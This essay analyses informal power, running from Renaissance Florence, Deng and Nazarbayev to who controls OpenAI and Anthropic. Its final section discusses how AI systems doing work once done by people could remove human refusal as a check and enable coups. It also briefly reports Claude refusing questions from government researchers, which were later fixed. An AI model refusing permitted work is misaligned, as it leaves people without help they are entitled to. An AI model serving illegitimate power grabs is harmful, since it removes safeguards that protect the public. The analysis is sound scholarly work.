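Anna and Dario know the same number of people, but Dario can hold up a message to Elena, while nobody needs Anna to pass anything on. Such a position can be fragile. As the last column shows, if Anna gets to know Elena, Carla loses more than half of her betweenness, though she keeps all her friends. The oligarchs could have weakened the Medici in the same way, by marrying into the families that depended on them.

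Padgett and Ansell used a related statistic to measure how centralized a whole network is. It is 1 when everyone connects only through one central person, and 0 when everyone is equally central. For marriages, it was 0.36 within the Medici party and 0.18 among the oligarchs. For business ties, the figures were 0.43 and 0.20.

This mattered in September 1434, when Cosimo was in exile in Venice. Rinaldo degli Albizzi, the oligarchs' leader, told his supporters to bring armed men to a square to seize the city hall. Only some of them came, and after looking around to see who else was there and consulting one another, they began to drift away. The Medici's supporters assembled at once, even though Cosimo was absent. Padgett and Ansell think the oligarchs had too many families of equal standing, each with a plausible claim to lead and all talking to one another, while the Medici's supporters had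 only one family to follow.

### Was the network really the reason?

Textbooks and software manuals often use Florence to show that connections can matter more than money or office. Wolfram's software documentation, for instance, notes that the Medici had neither the greatest wealth nor the most seats in the legislature. The Strozzi had more of both. But the seat counts in the data set researchers usually use cover 1282 to 1344, so they measure how distinguished a family's ancestors were, not who held office under Cosimo.

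The Medici lead the Strozzi by a wide margin on some measures. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* includes every route between two families, because news and favours do not always travel by the shortest one. On a network of fifteen families, the Medici score 0.65 and the Strozzi 0.33.

A test in *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) makes the Medici's position look less remarkable. It shuffled twenty marriage ties among sixteen families a thousand times, keeping each family's number of ties the same. The Medici were about as central in the shuffled networks as in the real one, so they may have been central simply because they had made more marriages than anyone else, rather than because they chose their partners cleverly. However, the test measured how close each family was to all the others, and Padgett and Ansell's argument depends more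 on how few ties the Medici's followers had.

The results also depend on which families are included. *Embedding the intrinsic relevance of vertices in network analysis* (2019) used seventeen families and found the ordinary betweenness scores "quite strange" because they did not fit the history books. The Medici ranked as most central once the measure also took account of each family's wealth. That may be a better measure, but researchers already know that the Medici won in Florence, so they can keep adjusting the measure until the Medici come first. Someone studying a current regime has no known answer to check against and so can't tell which adjustment is right.

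The winners also influenced the data, because Kent identified the Medici's opponents from the lists of people exiled after the Medici took over. She identified their supporters mainly from private letters. A family that had stayed out of the quarrel could appear as an enemy because Cosimo's side wanted it gone. A modern government that draws up a register of oligarchs could also list people because it wants them gone.

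Padgett and Ansell argue that Cosimo did not plan his rise, and that his enemies did much to create the network he relied on. After a revolt by wool workers in 1378, the oligarchs who regained control refused to marry into old families that had sided with the rebels, including the Medici. These families had to marry among themselves, across the whole city. On this account, the Medici realised what they could do with the resulting network only in the last years before 1434. If that is right, even a well-placed spy in Cosimo's household in 1420 would have found no plan to take power.

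### Deng Xiaoping after he retired

Deng Xiaoping led China through most of the 1980s without being head of state, prime minister or the formal leader of the Communist Party. In 1987 he left the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The party changed its rules to let someone outside the Standing Committee chair the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, and Deng remained its chairman.

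Outsiders had good reason to think Deng Xiaoping was still in charge. In May 1989 the party leader, Zhao Ziyang, told the visiting Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the party had decided in 1987 to keep relying on Deng for the most important questions. Deng's power had looked informal from outside, but it rested partly on a resolution that the party had kept secret from the public.

A few weeks later, Deng and other party elders sent the army against the protesters in Beijing, and Zhao lost his job. This showed that Deng could overrule the party's leader. But Deng still chaired the military commission, so the crackdown is not evidence of what he could do without a post.

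He gave up that chairmanship in November 1989 and the equivalent state post the following spring. His best-known remaining title was honorary chairman of the China Bridge Association. By 1991 his influence seemed to be fading. When a Shanghai newspaper ran articles that drew on his calls for bolder economic reform, publications in Beijing attacked them. Leaders who wanted to slow the reforms, including the party elder Chen Yun, appeared to have the advantage.

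In January 1992 Deng, aged 87, began touring southern China, where he praised the special economic zones and warned that leaders who opposed reform should step down. Hong Kong newspapers reported the trip, but the national press at first did not. Senior generals then declared their support for reform, the Politburo endorsed his views in March, and in October the party congress made a "socialist market economy" its official goal.

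The tour is better evidence of informal power than the crackdown because Deng no longer had any authority to give orders. It also suggests that his power had limits, since he would not have needed to bypass the national press if he could have telephoned instructions to Beijing. It is unclear how much of the change he caused. Many provincial leaders already wanted faster growth, and the party leader, Jiang Zemin, may have decided that the reformers were going to win. Deng made his last public appearance in 1994 and died in 1997. Outsiders still do not know when, during those three years, Jiang stopped needing his consent.

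### Nursultan Nazarbayev's lifetime appointment

Nursultan Nazarbayev had led Kazakhstan since Soviet times when he resigned as president in March 2019. He stayed on as leader of the ruling party, and a law passed the year before entitled him to chair the Security Council for life. His successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, renamed the capital Nur-Sultan after him. That October, a decree required Tokayev to consult him about many senior appointments.

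Most observers concluded that Nazarbayev was still the more powerful of the two, and some described the arrangement as dual power. They could point to his posts, the decree, his relatives' business interests and his close ally Karim Massimov, a former prime minister who ran the National Security Committee, the country's main intelligence service. Other evidence suggested that his position was weakening. Tokayev removed Nazarbayev's daughter Dariga as speaker of the Senate in 2020, and in November 2021 Nazarbayev announced that he would hand over the party leadership.

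On 2 January 2022, people in the oil town of Zhanaozen began protesting over fuel prices. The protests spread, and many crowds shouted "Old man, go away!", meaning Nazarbayev. In Almaty, the largest city, armed groups stormed government buildings. On 5 January, Tokayev announced he was taking over as chairman of the Security Council, although the law still gave Nazarbayev that post for life. He dismissed Massimov and asked a Russian-led alliance for troops, which began arriving the next day. Prosecutors soon charged Massimov with treason. By the official count, 238 people died in the unrest.

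Several of Nazarbayev's relatives lost senior jobs within weeks. He reappeared in a video on 18 January, calling himself a pensioner and denying any conflict among the country's leaders. A referendum in June removed his special status from the constitution, and in September the capital's name reverted to Astana.

The crisis showed that by mid-January Nazarbayev could not protect his own position or his family's, despite his legal right to a post for life. Many of his relatives and allies lost important jobs, which also showed how many of them had still held such jobs at the end of 2021.

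But we can't tell from those dismissals how much power he had used in the previous three years. He might have been making the main decisions until the day he fell. Or Tokayev might have been gradually taking them over without showing it, in which case the change only became public in January. Tokayev called the violence an attempted coup, and a court later sentenced Massimov to eighteen years in prison after a closed trial. Nazarbayev's spokesman said he had given up the Security Council voluntarily. Tokayev and Nazarbayev both had strong reasons to give the accounts they did, and little independent evidence has come out to check them.

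The Turkish government that defied the generals in 2007 could call an election and win it. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan was much less secure in early January 2022, and nobody knows whether he would have prevailed without Russian support.

### Photographs, careers and purges

Observers of closed regimes have long used public ceremonies to try to work out who holds power. On 28 June 1953, *Pravda* listed the Soviet leaders who had been to the opera the night before, and left out the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. His colleagues had arrested him two days earlier but did not announce the arrest until July. Xi Jinping, who was expected to become China's next leader, also disappeared from public view for two weeks in September 2012. His absence set off rumours of a power struggle, but he returned and took over the party in November.

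Single absences are easy to overinterpret, so researchers now use thousands of appearances. Keller (2015) collected 19,000 public appearances by 300 top Chinese officials between 2003 and 2014, and used network analysis to study who appeared with whom. Political closeness is hard to tell from ordinary work. Suppose the prime minister and the trade minister appear together forty times in a year. If their jobs alone would have brought them together thirty-eight times, only the other two appearances could be a sign of political closeness. Officials who organise these events also know that people are watching, and may put two rivals side by side to hide a quarrel.

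Public appearances can also reveal connections between people who never appear together. Huhe warns in *Who are in charge, who do I work with* that studying only pairs will miss indirect relationships and hidden coalitions. Two of Cosimo's supporters might have been on the same side without having any tie to each other.

Officials' careers are another source of evidence. Keller's *Moving Beyond Factions* (2016) distinguishes two ways scholars have looked for factions in the Chinese leadership. Some read insider accounts and judge who is allied with whom. Others infer alliances from public facts, such as whether two officials come from the same province or once worked in the same office. Insiders may know things that no biography contains, but they also spread gossip and settle scores. Public biographies are easier to check, but a shared past is weak evidence of friendship. Two men who rose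 through the same provincial government may be patron and protégé, or may have spent ten years competing for the same promotion. An alliance that appears in both kinds of source is more believable, provided the insiders did not infer it from the biographies.

Purges can reveal hidden ties. The political scientist Yuhua Wang used network analysis of China's anti-corruption campaigns, along with two historical cases, to argue that a leader who has not yet consolidated power does best to attack a strong rival's outlying associates first. This reduces the risk that the rival will strike back or that the party will split. An observer might therefore anticipate a struggle at the top when minor officials with the same patron start to disappear. But prosecutors choose whom to investigate and whom to link them to, so a network built from their cases has the same weakness as one built from the Medici's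 exile lists.

### Scoring dictators

These methods need experts on one country. To compare dictatorships, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built an index of personalism for *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). It measures how far power has moved from the ruling group to the leader himself. For each year of each regime, coders answered eight questions:

- Does access to high office depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
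- Did the leader create a new party to support him after taking power?
- Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee?
- Does that committee merely approve his decisions, or not exist at all?
- Does he personally control the security services?
- Has he created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself?
- Does he promote officers for their loyalty, or because they belong to his own group?
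- Does he imprison or kill officers without a fair trial?

Adding up the yeses would treat every item as equally telling. Geddes and her colleagues instead used a statistical model from educational testing, where a hard question reveals more about the best students than an easy one. In its usual form, the model is

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the leader's unobserved level of personalism, b is the level at which yes and no are equally likely, and a describes how sharply the item separates leaders above that level from leaders below it. For example, if a leader has a θ of 1 and every item has an a of 1, an easy item with a b of 0 has a 73 per cent chance of a yes, while a hard item with a b of 3 has a 12 per cent chance. A computer estimates the most plausible θ from the pattern of answers.

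The questions are specific enough for two coders to compare their answers, which makes them more useful than the label "strongman". But to answer any of the eight, a coder must already know who the leader is. In Kazakhstan in 2020, officials might have owed their jobs to Nazarbayev or to Tokayev, and almost every answer depends on which of them the coder treats as the leader. In China in early 1992, a coder who went by the list of offices would have scored Jiang and missed Deng.

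Several items can also lead to the exercise fallacy, because a ruler who fears his generals may create a private guard, while one whose generals would never disobey him doesn't need to pay for one.

*Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies* (Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Lawrence Sumner, 2020) uses the same family of models to estimate how far each dictator has consolidated power over the rest of the elite from year to year. Consolidation is broader than personalism, because a leader who dominates through a long-established party might have consolidated a great deal of power without founding his own party or guard. Having both measures is useful mainly when they diverge, because a country specialist can then look for the reason.

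A model of this sort also produces a margin of error, which can mislead because it reflects how well the coders' answers fit together. If all the coders relied on the same newspapers and histories, and those sources were wrong about who was giving the orders, the margin of error could be small even though the answers were wrong.

### Why power can vanish overnight

Helmke and Levitsky suggest asking people what they expect, for example by surveying judges on whether a new government would let them keep their jobs. In a dictatorship, the people who know most about the regime may be afraid to answer truthfully. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misrepresent in public what they want in private because they fear the consequences of being honest.

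In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used this idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join in. He illustrated it with a society of ten people:

| Thresholds, in per cent | Number who end up protesting |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
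| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |

With the first set of thresholds, one person protests whatever the others do. That makes 10 per cent, which is too few to bring in anyone else, so the protest stops there. The second set differs only in that one person is slightly braver and joins at 10 per cent. That makes 20 per cent, which brings in the next person, and so on until all but one are protesting. Before the braver person joined, an outsider could not have told the two societies apart.

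A retired ruler's hold over officials can work the same way. Each official obeys him because the others do, and anyone who disobeyed alone would lose his job. If enough officials believe that the rest are about to stop obeying, they can all stop within days, even if his money, friends and legal rights haven't changed. Informal rules can also disappear quickly for this reason. Helmke and Levitsky point out that Chinese families had practised foot-binding for centuries and gave it up within a generation, once enough of them agreed to let their sons marry women with natural feet.

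The events of January 2022 in Kazakhstan fit this account quite well. When Tokayev took over the Security Council and Russia sent troops at his request, any official still waiting to see which man to obey could tell it was Tokayev. But the theory fits almost any sudden collapse, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. A slow transfer of power to Tokayev that only became public in January would have looked much the same.

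Kuran accepted that his theory could not predict when a revolution would happen, and considered this central to it. He did have some evidence that people had been hiding their views, or at least had not known one another's. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5 per cent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, while 76 per cent said it had completely surprised them. What people say after a collapse can also mislead, because those who served the old regime have a reason to claim that they always hated it. Letters, diaries and confidential surveys from before the change are better evidence, where they exist.

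Power that depends on expectations is more fragile in some cases than in others. Cosimo's opponents had him arrested and exiled in 1433, but his supporters still rallied to him a year later. Most of them had no other route into the Florentine elite, so they would have had no one to turn to if they had abandoned the Medici. Nazarbayev's officials, however, could turn to Tokayev, because Nazarbayev had given him the presidency.

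## What have disputes over AI companies shown about who controls them?

A company's owners may have little say in what it does. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means estimated that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to overrule them. Still, it should be easier to find out who controls a company than who controls a dictatorship, because a company's charter sets out who appoints the directors and its share register lists who can vote.

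### Owning shares and directing a company

Founders can separate votes from ownership by issuing more than one class of shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about 60 per cent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The finance professor Jay Ritter found that 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

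Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went further when it joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, however many other shares the company issues. Public shareholders therefore have no voting power on those matters as measured by the Banzhaf index, like Luxembourg in 1958. Their votes matter only if no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the founders' share, because the company then counts that share in line with the public vote.

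Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the joint share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three others to agree with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power himself. The formal difference is real, but the other six founders may rarely outvote Amodei, because the seven have worked together for years and two of them are brother and sister.

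Control can also pass through a chain of companies. Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of a holding company, which owns 51 per cent of a bank, which owns 51 per cent of a factory. The family has a claim on only about 13 per cent of the factory's profits (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51), but it can win the vote at each company.

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) traced chains like this around the world, starting from 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database. They found that the ownership network was shaped like a bow tie. Shareholders on one side owned parts of a small core of firms, which owned one another and the firms on the other side. The researchers calculated that 737 shareholders had 80 per cent of the control over the transnational corporations, weighted by revenue, and that a group of 147 firms in the core, mostly financial institutions,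 had nearly 40 per cent.

These figures describe control that shareholders could have, calculated from the size of their holdings. The calculation assigned full control of a firm to anyone with more than half its shares. If nobody had that many, it divided control in proportion to each shareholder's stake. But holding shares is different from directing a firm, and treating these holdings as power would be the vehicle fallacy. Barclays ranked first, and it then owned a large index-fund business that held shares in thousands of companies for its clients and had little interest in running them. The 147 firms would also have to act together to use their combined power, and the study had no evidence that they did.

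Shareholders can have power over a company even without votes. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no vote on most matters, but they also supply much of its computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus, quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic would also be in serious trouble if either supplier stopped delivering, and a count of shareholder votes would miss that dependence.

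### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about as much formal power as a board can have. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors could not vote on who sat on the board, and the company advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. Altman, the chief executive, owned almost no shares.

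On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day, and so did several senior researchers.

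On Saturday, staff and investors began pressing the directors to take Altman back. A senior executive told employees that the dismissal was not about malfeasance or the company's safety practices, which left them unsure why he had been dismissed. The directors still gave no details. During the crisis, they also asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would merge with OpenAI, but the companies did not merge.

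Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

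Late on Tuesday the two sides announced a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, while Sutskever, McCauley and Toner would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. As concessions, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman agreed to an inquiry. The law firm that conducted it concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. He then rejoined the board.

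### Why did the directors give way?

Nobody disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman, so the formal rules do not explain why the directors lost. The employees may have had the real power. OpenAI's value depended on a few hundred people with rare skills, and without them the directors would have controlled an almost empty company. But the employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may have been partly a bluff, since one of them later told *Business Insider* that nobody had wanted to go. Some may also have signed the letter because their colleagues had. As in Kuran's model of protest, each new name made it safer to sign and riskier not to.

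Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave OpenAI more credible because it could offer them jobs and computers and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Other investors had less to offer, but Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart. They may therefore have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because investors influenced them without having to threaten anyone.

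The directors' conduct may have mattered as much. They had apparently not prepared for a revolt, they did not explain their decision, and one of the four changed sides. If they had published detailed evidence against Altman on Friday, fewer employees might have signed.

Some of that evidence came out two years later, in a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had filed in 2024 claiming the company had abandoned its charitable mission. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo on Altman's behaviour, much of it based on material from Murati. He had sent it in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak. After the dismissal, Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The executives' public positions that Monday did not show how the dismissal had come about.

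Even with every document, there may be no way to divide the credit. Here are some invented chances that Altman would return:

| | Microsoft offers no jobs | Microsoft offers jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Employees do not threaten to leave** | 10% | 20% |
| **Employees threaten to leave** | 40% | 90% |

Dahl's formula gives Microsoft's offer a power of 0.1 if the employees stay quiet and 0.5 if they threaten to leave. It gives the employees' threat a power of 0.3 without Microsoft's offer and 0.7 with it. The offer and the threat each made the other more powerful, so Microsoft's share of the result has no single value.

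Lobbying by investors was probably not enough by itself to make the directors give way. Investors were already lobbying them over the weekend, and the directors responded by hiring Shear. They gave way only after Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter.

A researcher would want to know how many employees had signed the letter before they heard about Microsoft's offer, and whether those with few shares were slower to sign. Private messages could show whether people really planned to leave. The directors' notes from Tuesday would be more useful still, because what the directors feared mattered more than what would have happened. If they mainly feared that Microsoft would cut off OpenAI's computing power, the letter may have been less important than it looked.

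### Who controls OpenAI now?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court, but OpenAI changed its plan without either of them doing so. It seems to have acted on how it expected them to respond, which is called an anticipated reaction, though it was also facing Elon Musk's lawsuit and public criticism from former employees.

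OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 22.5 per cent of the company, Microsoft owns 23.3 per cent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The Foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. Under the terms the attorneys general negotiated, the directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions, and a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

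These rights are similar to the one the old board used in 2023, so they may be just as hard to use. The Foundation would also use them only if it disagreed with the company, which is unlikely while mostly the same people sit on both boards. If the Foundation never removes a director, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it is satisfied with the company's directors or whether those directors are overseeing themselves.

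The courts had done little to settle who should control OpenAI by the time it finished restructuring. In March 2025 a federal judge refused Musk's request to block the restructuring before a trial, which left the company free to proceed but did not establish that its plan was lawful.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute did not involve shareholders or directors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of how the dispute began on a court opinion.

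Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

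The department could have just cancelled the contract, worth an estimated $200 million. According to press reports, officials had also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry in the national interest. Instead, Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" to the department's systems. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

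The supply chain risk designation went much further than cancelling a contract. It allowed the government to stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked most of Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in March and ruled for the company in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she considered the designation "unlawful retaliation". The law at issue, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. She found that the department had been punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public,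 which violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not have to treat Anthropic as an enemy. The majority also found that the department had skipped steps required before excluding a supplier, but decided that this had made no difference.

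The evidence for the risk was fairly thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation because it would break the company's terms. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. But the judges only asked whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they deferred to him because national security was at stake. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

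The two courts looked at the same events and disagreed about what caused them. Judge Lin thought the department was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Anthropic refused and spoke out within the same few days, so the timing fits either explanation. A better test would be how the department treated a company that refused the same term and kept quiet, but there was no such company.

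### Who won?

By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and the restrictions under the 2018 law remained in force. The California injunction still blocked the designation under section 3252. The department had said in September that it no longer used Anthropic's products.

The department removed Claude from its systems, but it never got the right to use Claude for anything lawful, which it had demanded in February. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the department, the customer it had wanted to apply them to. No contract survived because each side could veto terms it disliked and neither could make the other accept the terms it preferred.

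The department could give up Claude partly because it had other suppliers. It had already arranged to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI quickly reached a new agreement with it after Anthropic refused. If Anthropic had been the only company with a capable model, removing Claude within 180 days would have been much harder.

Anthropic could also do without the department's money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the whole contract was worth about 1 per cent of one quarter's sales. The designation threatened far more revenue, because many of Anthropic's other customers also sell to the government. We cannot tell how many of them would have left if the California court had not stepped in.

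Keeping a prohibition in a contract does not give a company control over how a customer uses its product. If the company cannot see what the customer is doing, it has to rely on the customer to obey the contract. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in Iran. He said that Anthropic did not know, and that such a use would not have broken its rules.

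The ruling may have its largest effect on companies that never go to court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in the way of its operations. A company that knows this may leave such restrictions out of its contracts. There would then be no refusal, designation or lawsuit, and a researcher would probably conclude that the company had never wanted restrictions. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. That seems fair as a description of the government's methods, but the department still faced real resistance, since two courts reviewed its actions and one stopped part of them.

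### A trust that can replace the directors

Anthropic has its own version of the power that OpenAI's board tried to use. The company is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to put the public interest ahead of profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this was not enough, because the directors still answered only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it a special share for electing directors.

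*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust's share entitled it to elect more directors in stages. The charter, as quoted in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, set the last stage for eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or May 2027 at the latest. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors, a majority.

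In practice, the trust lacked a board majority for part of 2026. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. If the board had split evenly, the chief executive would normally have had the casting vote. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, so they may not have expected a disagreement.

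NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors who were willing to do it, or replace those who were not. Like OpenAI's board when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, those directors would have the legal authority to remove him but could not be certain that the staff would follow them.

The founders could also resist the trust. They elect the directors the trust doesn't, and on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they and the employees can together overrule it. Anthropic has acknowledged since 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It designed this as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly, but the safeguard also limits how far the trustees can push the people they supervise.

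Outsiders have had to work out much of this from incomplete information. In late October, a few days before Anthropic's prospectus became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Loops also found references in the charter to an unpublished voting agreement, and raised the possibility that it might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. If it did, choosing a majority of the board would give the trust less control than it appears to.

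The trust's power to elect most of the board was meant to make managers accountable, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its managers, on its nominating committee. This gives her influence over who joins the board.

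The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but there is no publicly known case of it removing one, or of its directors outvoting the founders on a major decision. The trustees may have agreed with everything the company did, raised objections in private and won, or kept quiet because they expected to lose. The public record would look the same in each case, and the trustees' distinguished careers do not show which is true. In the autumn of 2026 they included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Both would be hard to ignore if they objected in public, but it is unclear whether they would risk a public fight.

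Private minutes could help, especially if they showed that the founders had changed a plan after a trustee objected. The clearest test would be a disagreement between the trustees and the founders in which neither would give way.

### Winning on one question

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War showed that the company could refuse Hegseth's terms. There was no public sign that the trustees or the major investors wanted to accept them, so the dispute did not show who would have decided if the trustees had wanted to refuse and the founders had wanted to sign.

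OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in November 2023, but this did not show that they ran the company. Nearly all of them wanted the same thing, and a rich company was offering them jobs. If they had disagreed among themselves about a product release or a military contract, they would have had much less influence, even though their skills would have been just as valuable. When OpenAI changed its restructuring plan in 2025, it had been negotiating with the two attorneys general.

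Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". His refusal in February is some evidence that Anthropic will resist political pressure, but resisting business pressure would cost it far more. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that $69.8 billion of it falls due within a year. Turning down a $200 million customer is weak evidence that Anthropic could turn down Amazon or Google.

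## How could AI remove checks on power that nobody records?

OpenAI's charter gave its employees no say over who ran the company. But when the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, employees helped to bring him back by threatening to quit, because the directors could not replace the work of 700 people. Rulers and managers have always depended on people who could refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. If AI systems did that work instead, leaders would no longer need those people's consent, even if laws, offices and elections stayed the same.

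*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks.

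We know about these refusals because Nixon gave the order. A president who expects his officials to refuse will often not give such an order. This is another anticipated reaction, and historians can't count these cases the way they can count resignations.

### How many people does a leader need?

In a hypothetical example, a president wants to cancel an election. Each person whose help he needs has a 90 per cent chance of complying, and a single refusal would stop him.

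| People who must cooperate | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

If software replaces 45 of the 50, his chance of success rises from 0.5 per cent to 59 per cent. The other five are no more loyal than before, and the constitution hasn't changed. Nobody would have listed the 45 as veto players, because no rule required their agreement.

The table makes a large staff look safer than it is, because people don't decide independently. They watch one another, as in Kuran's model of protest, and fifty officers may all obey because each expects the rest to. A plot can also succeed even if some people refuse. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

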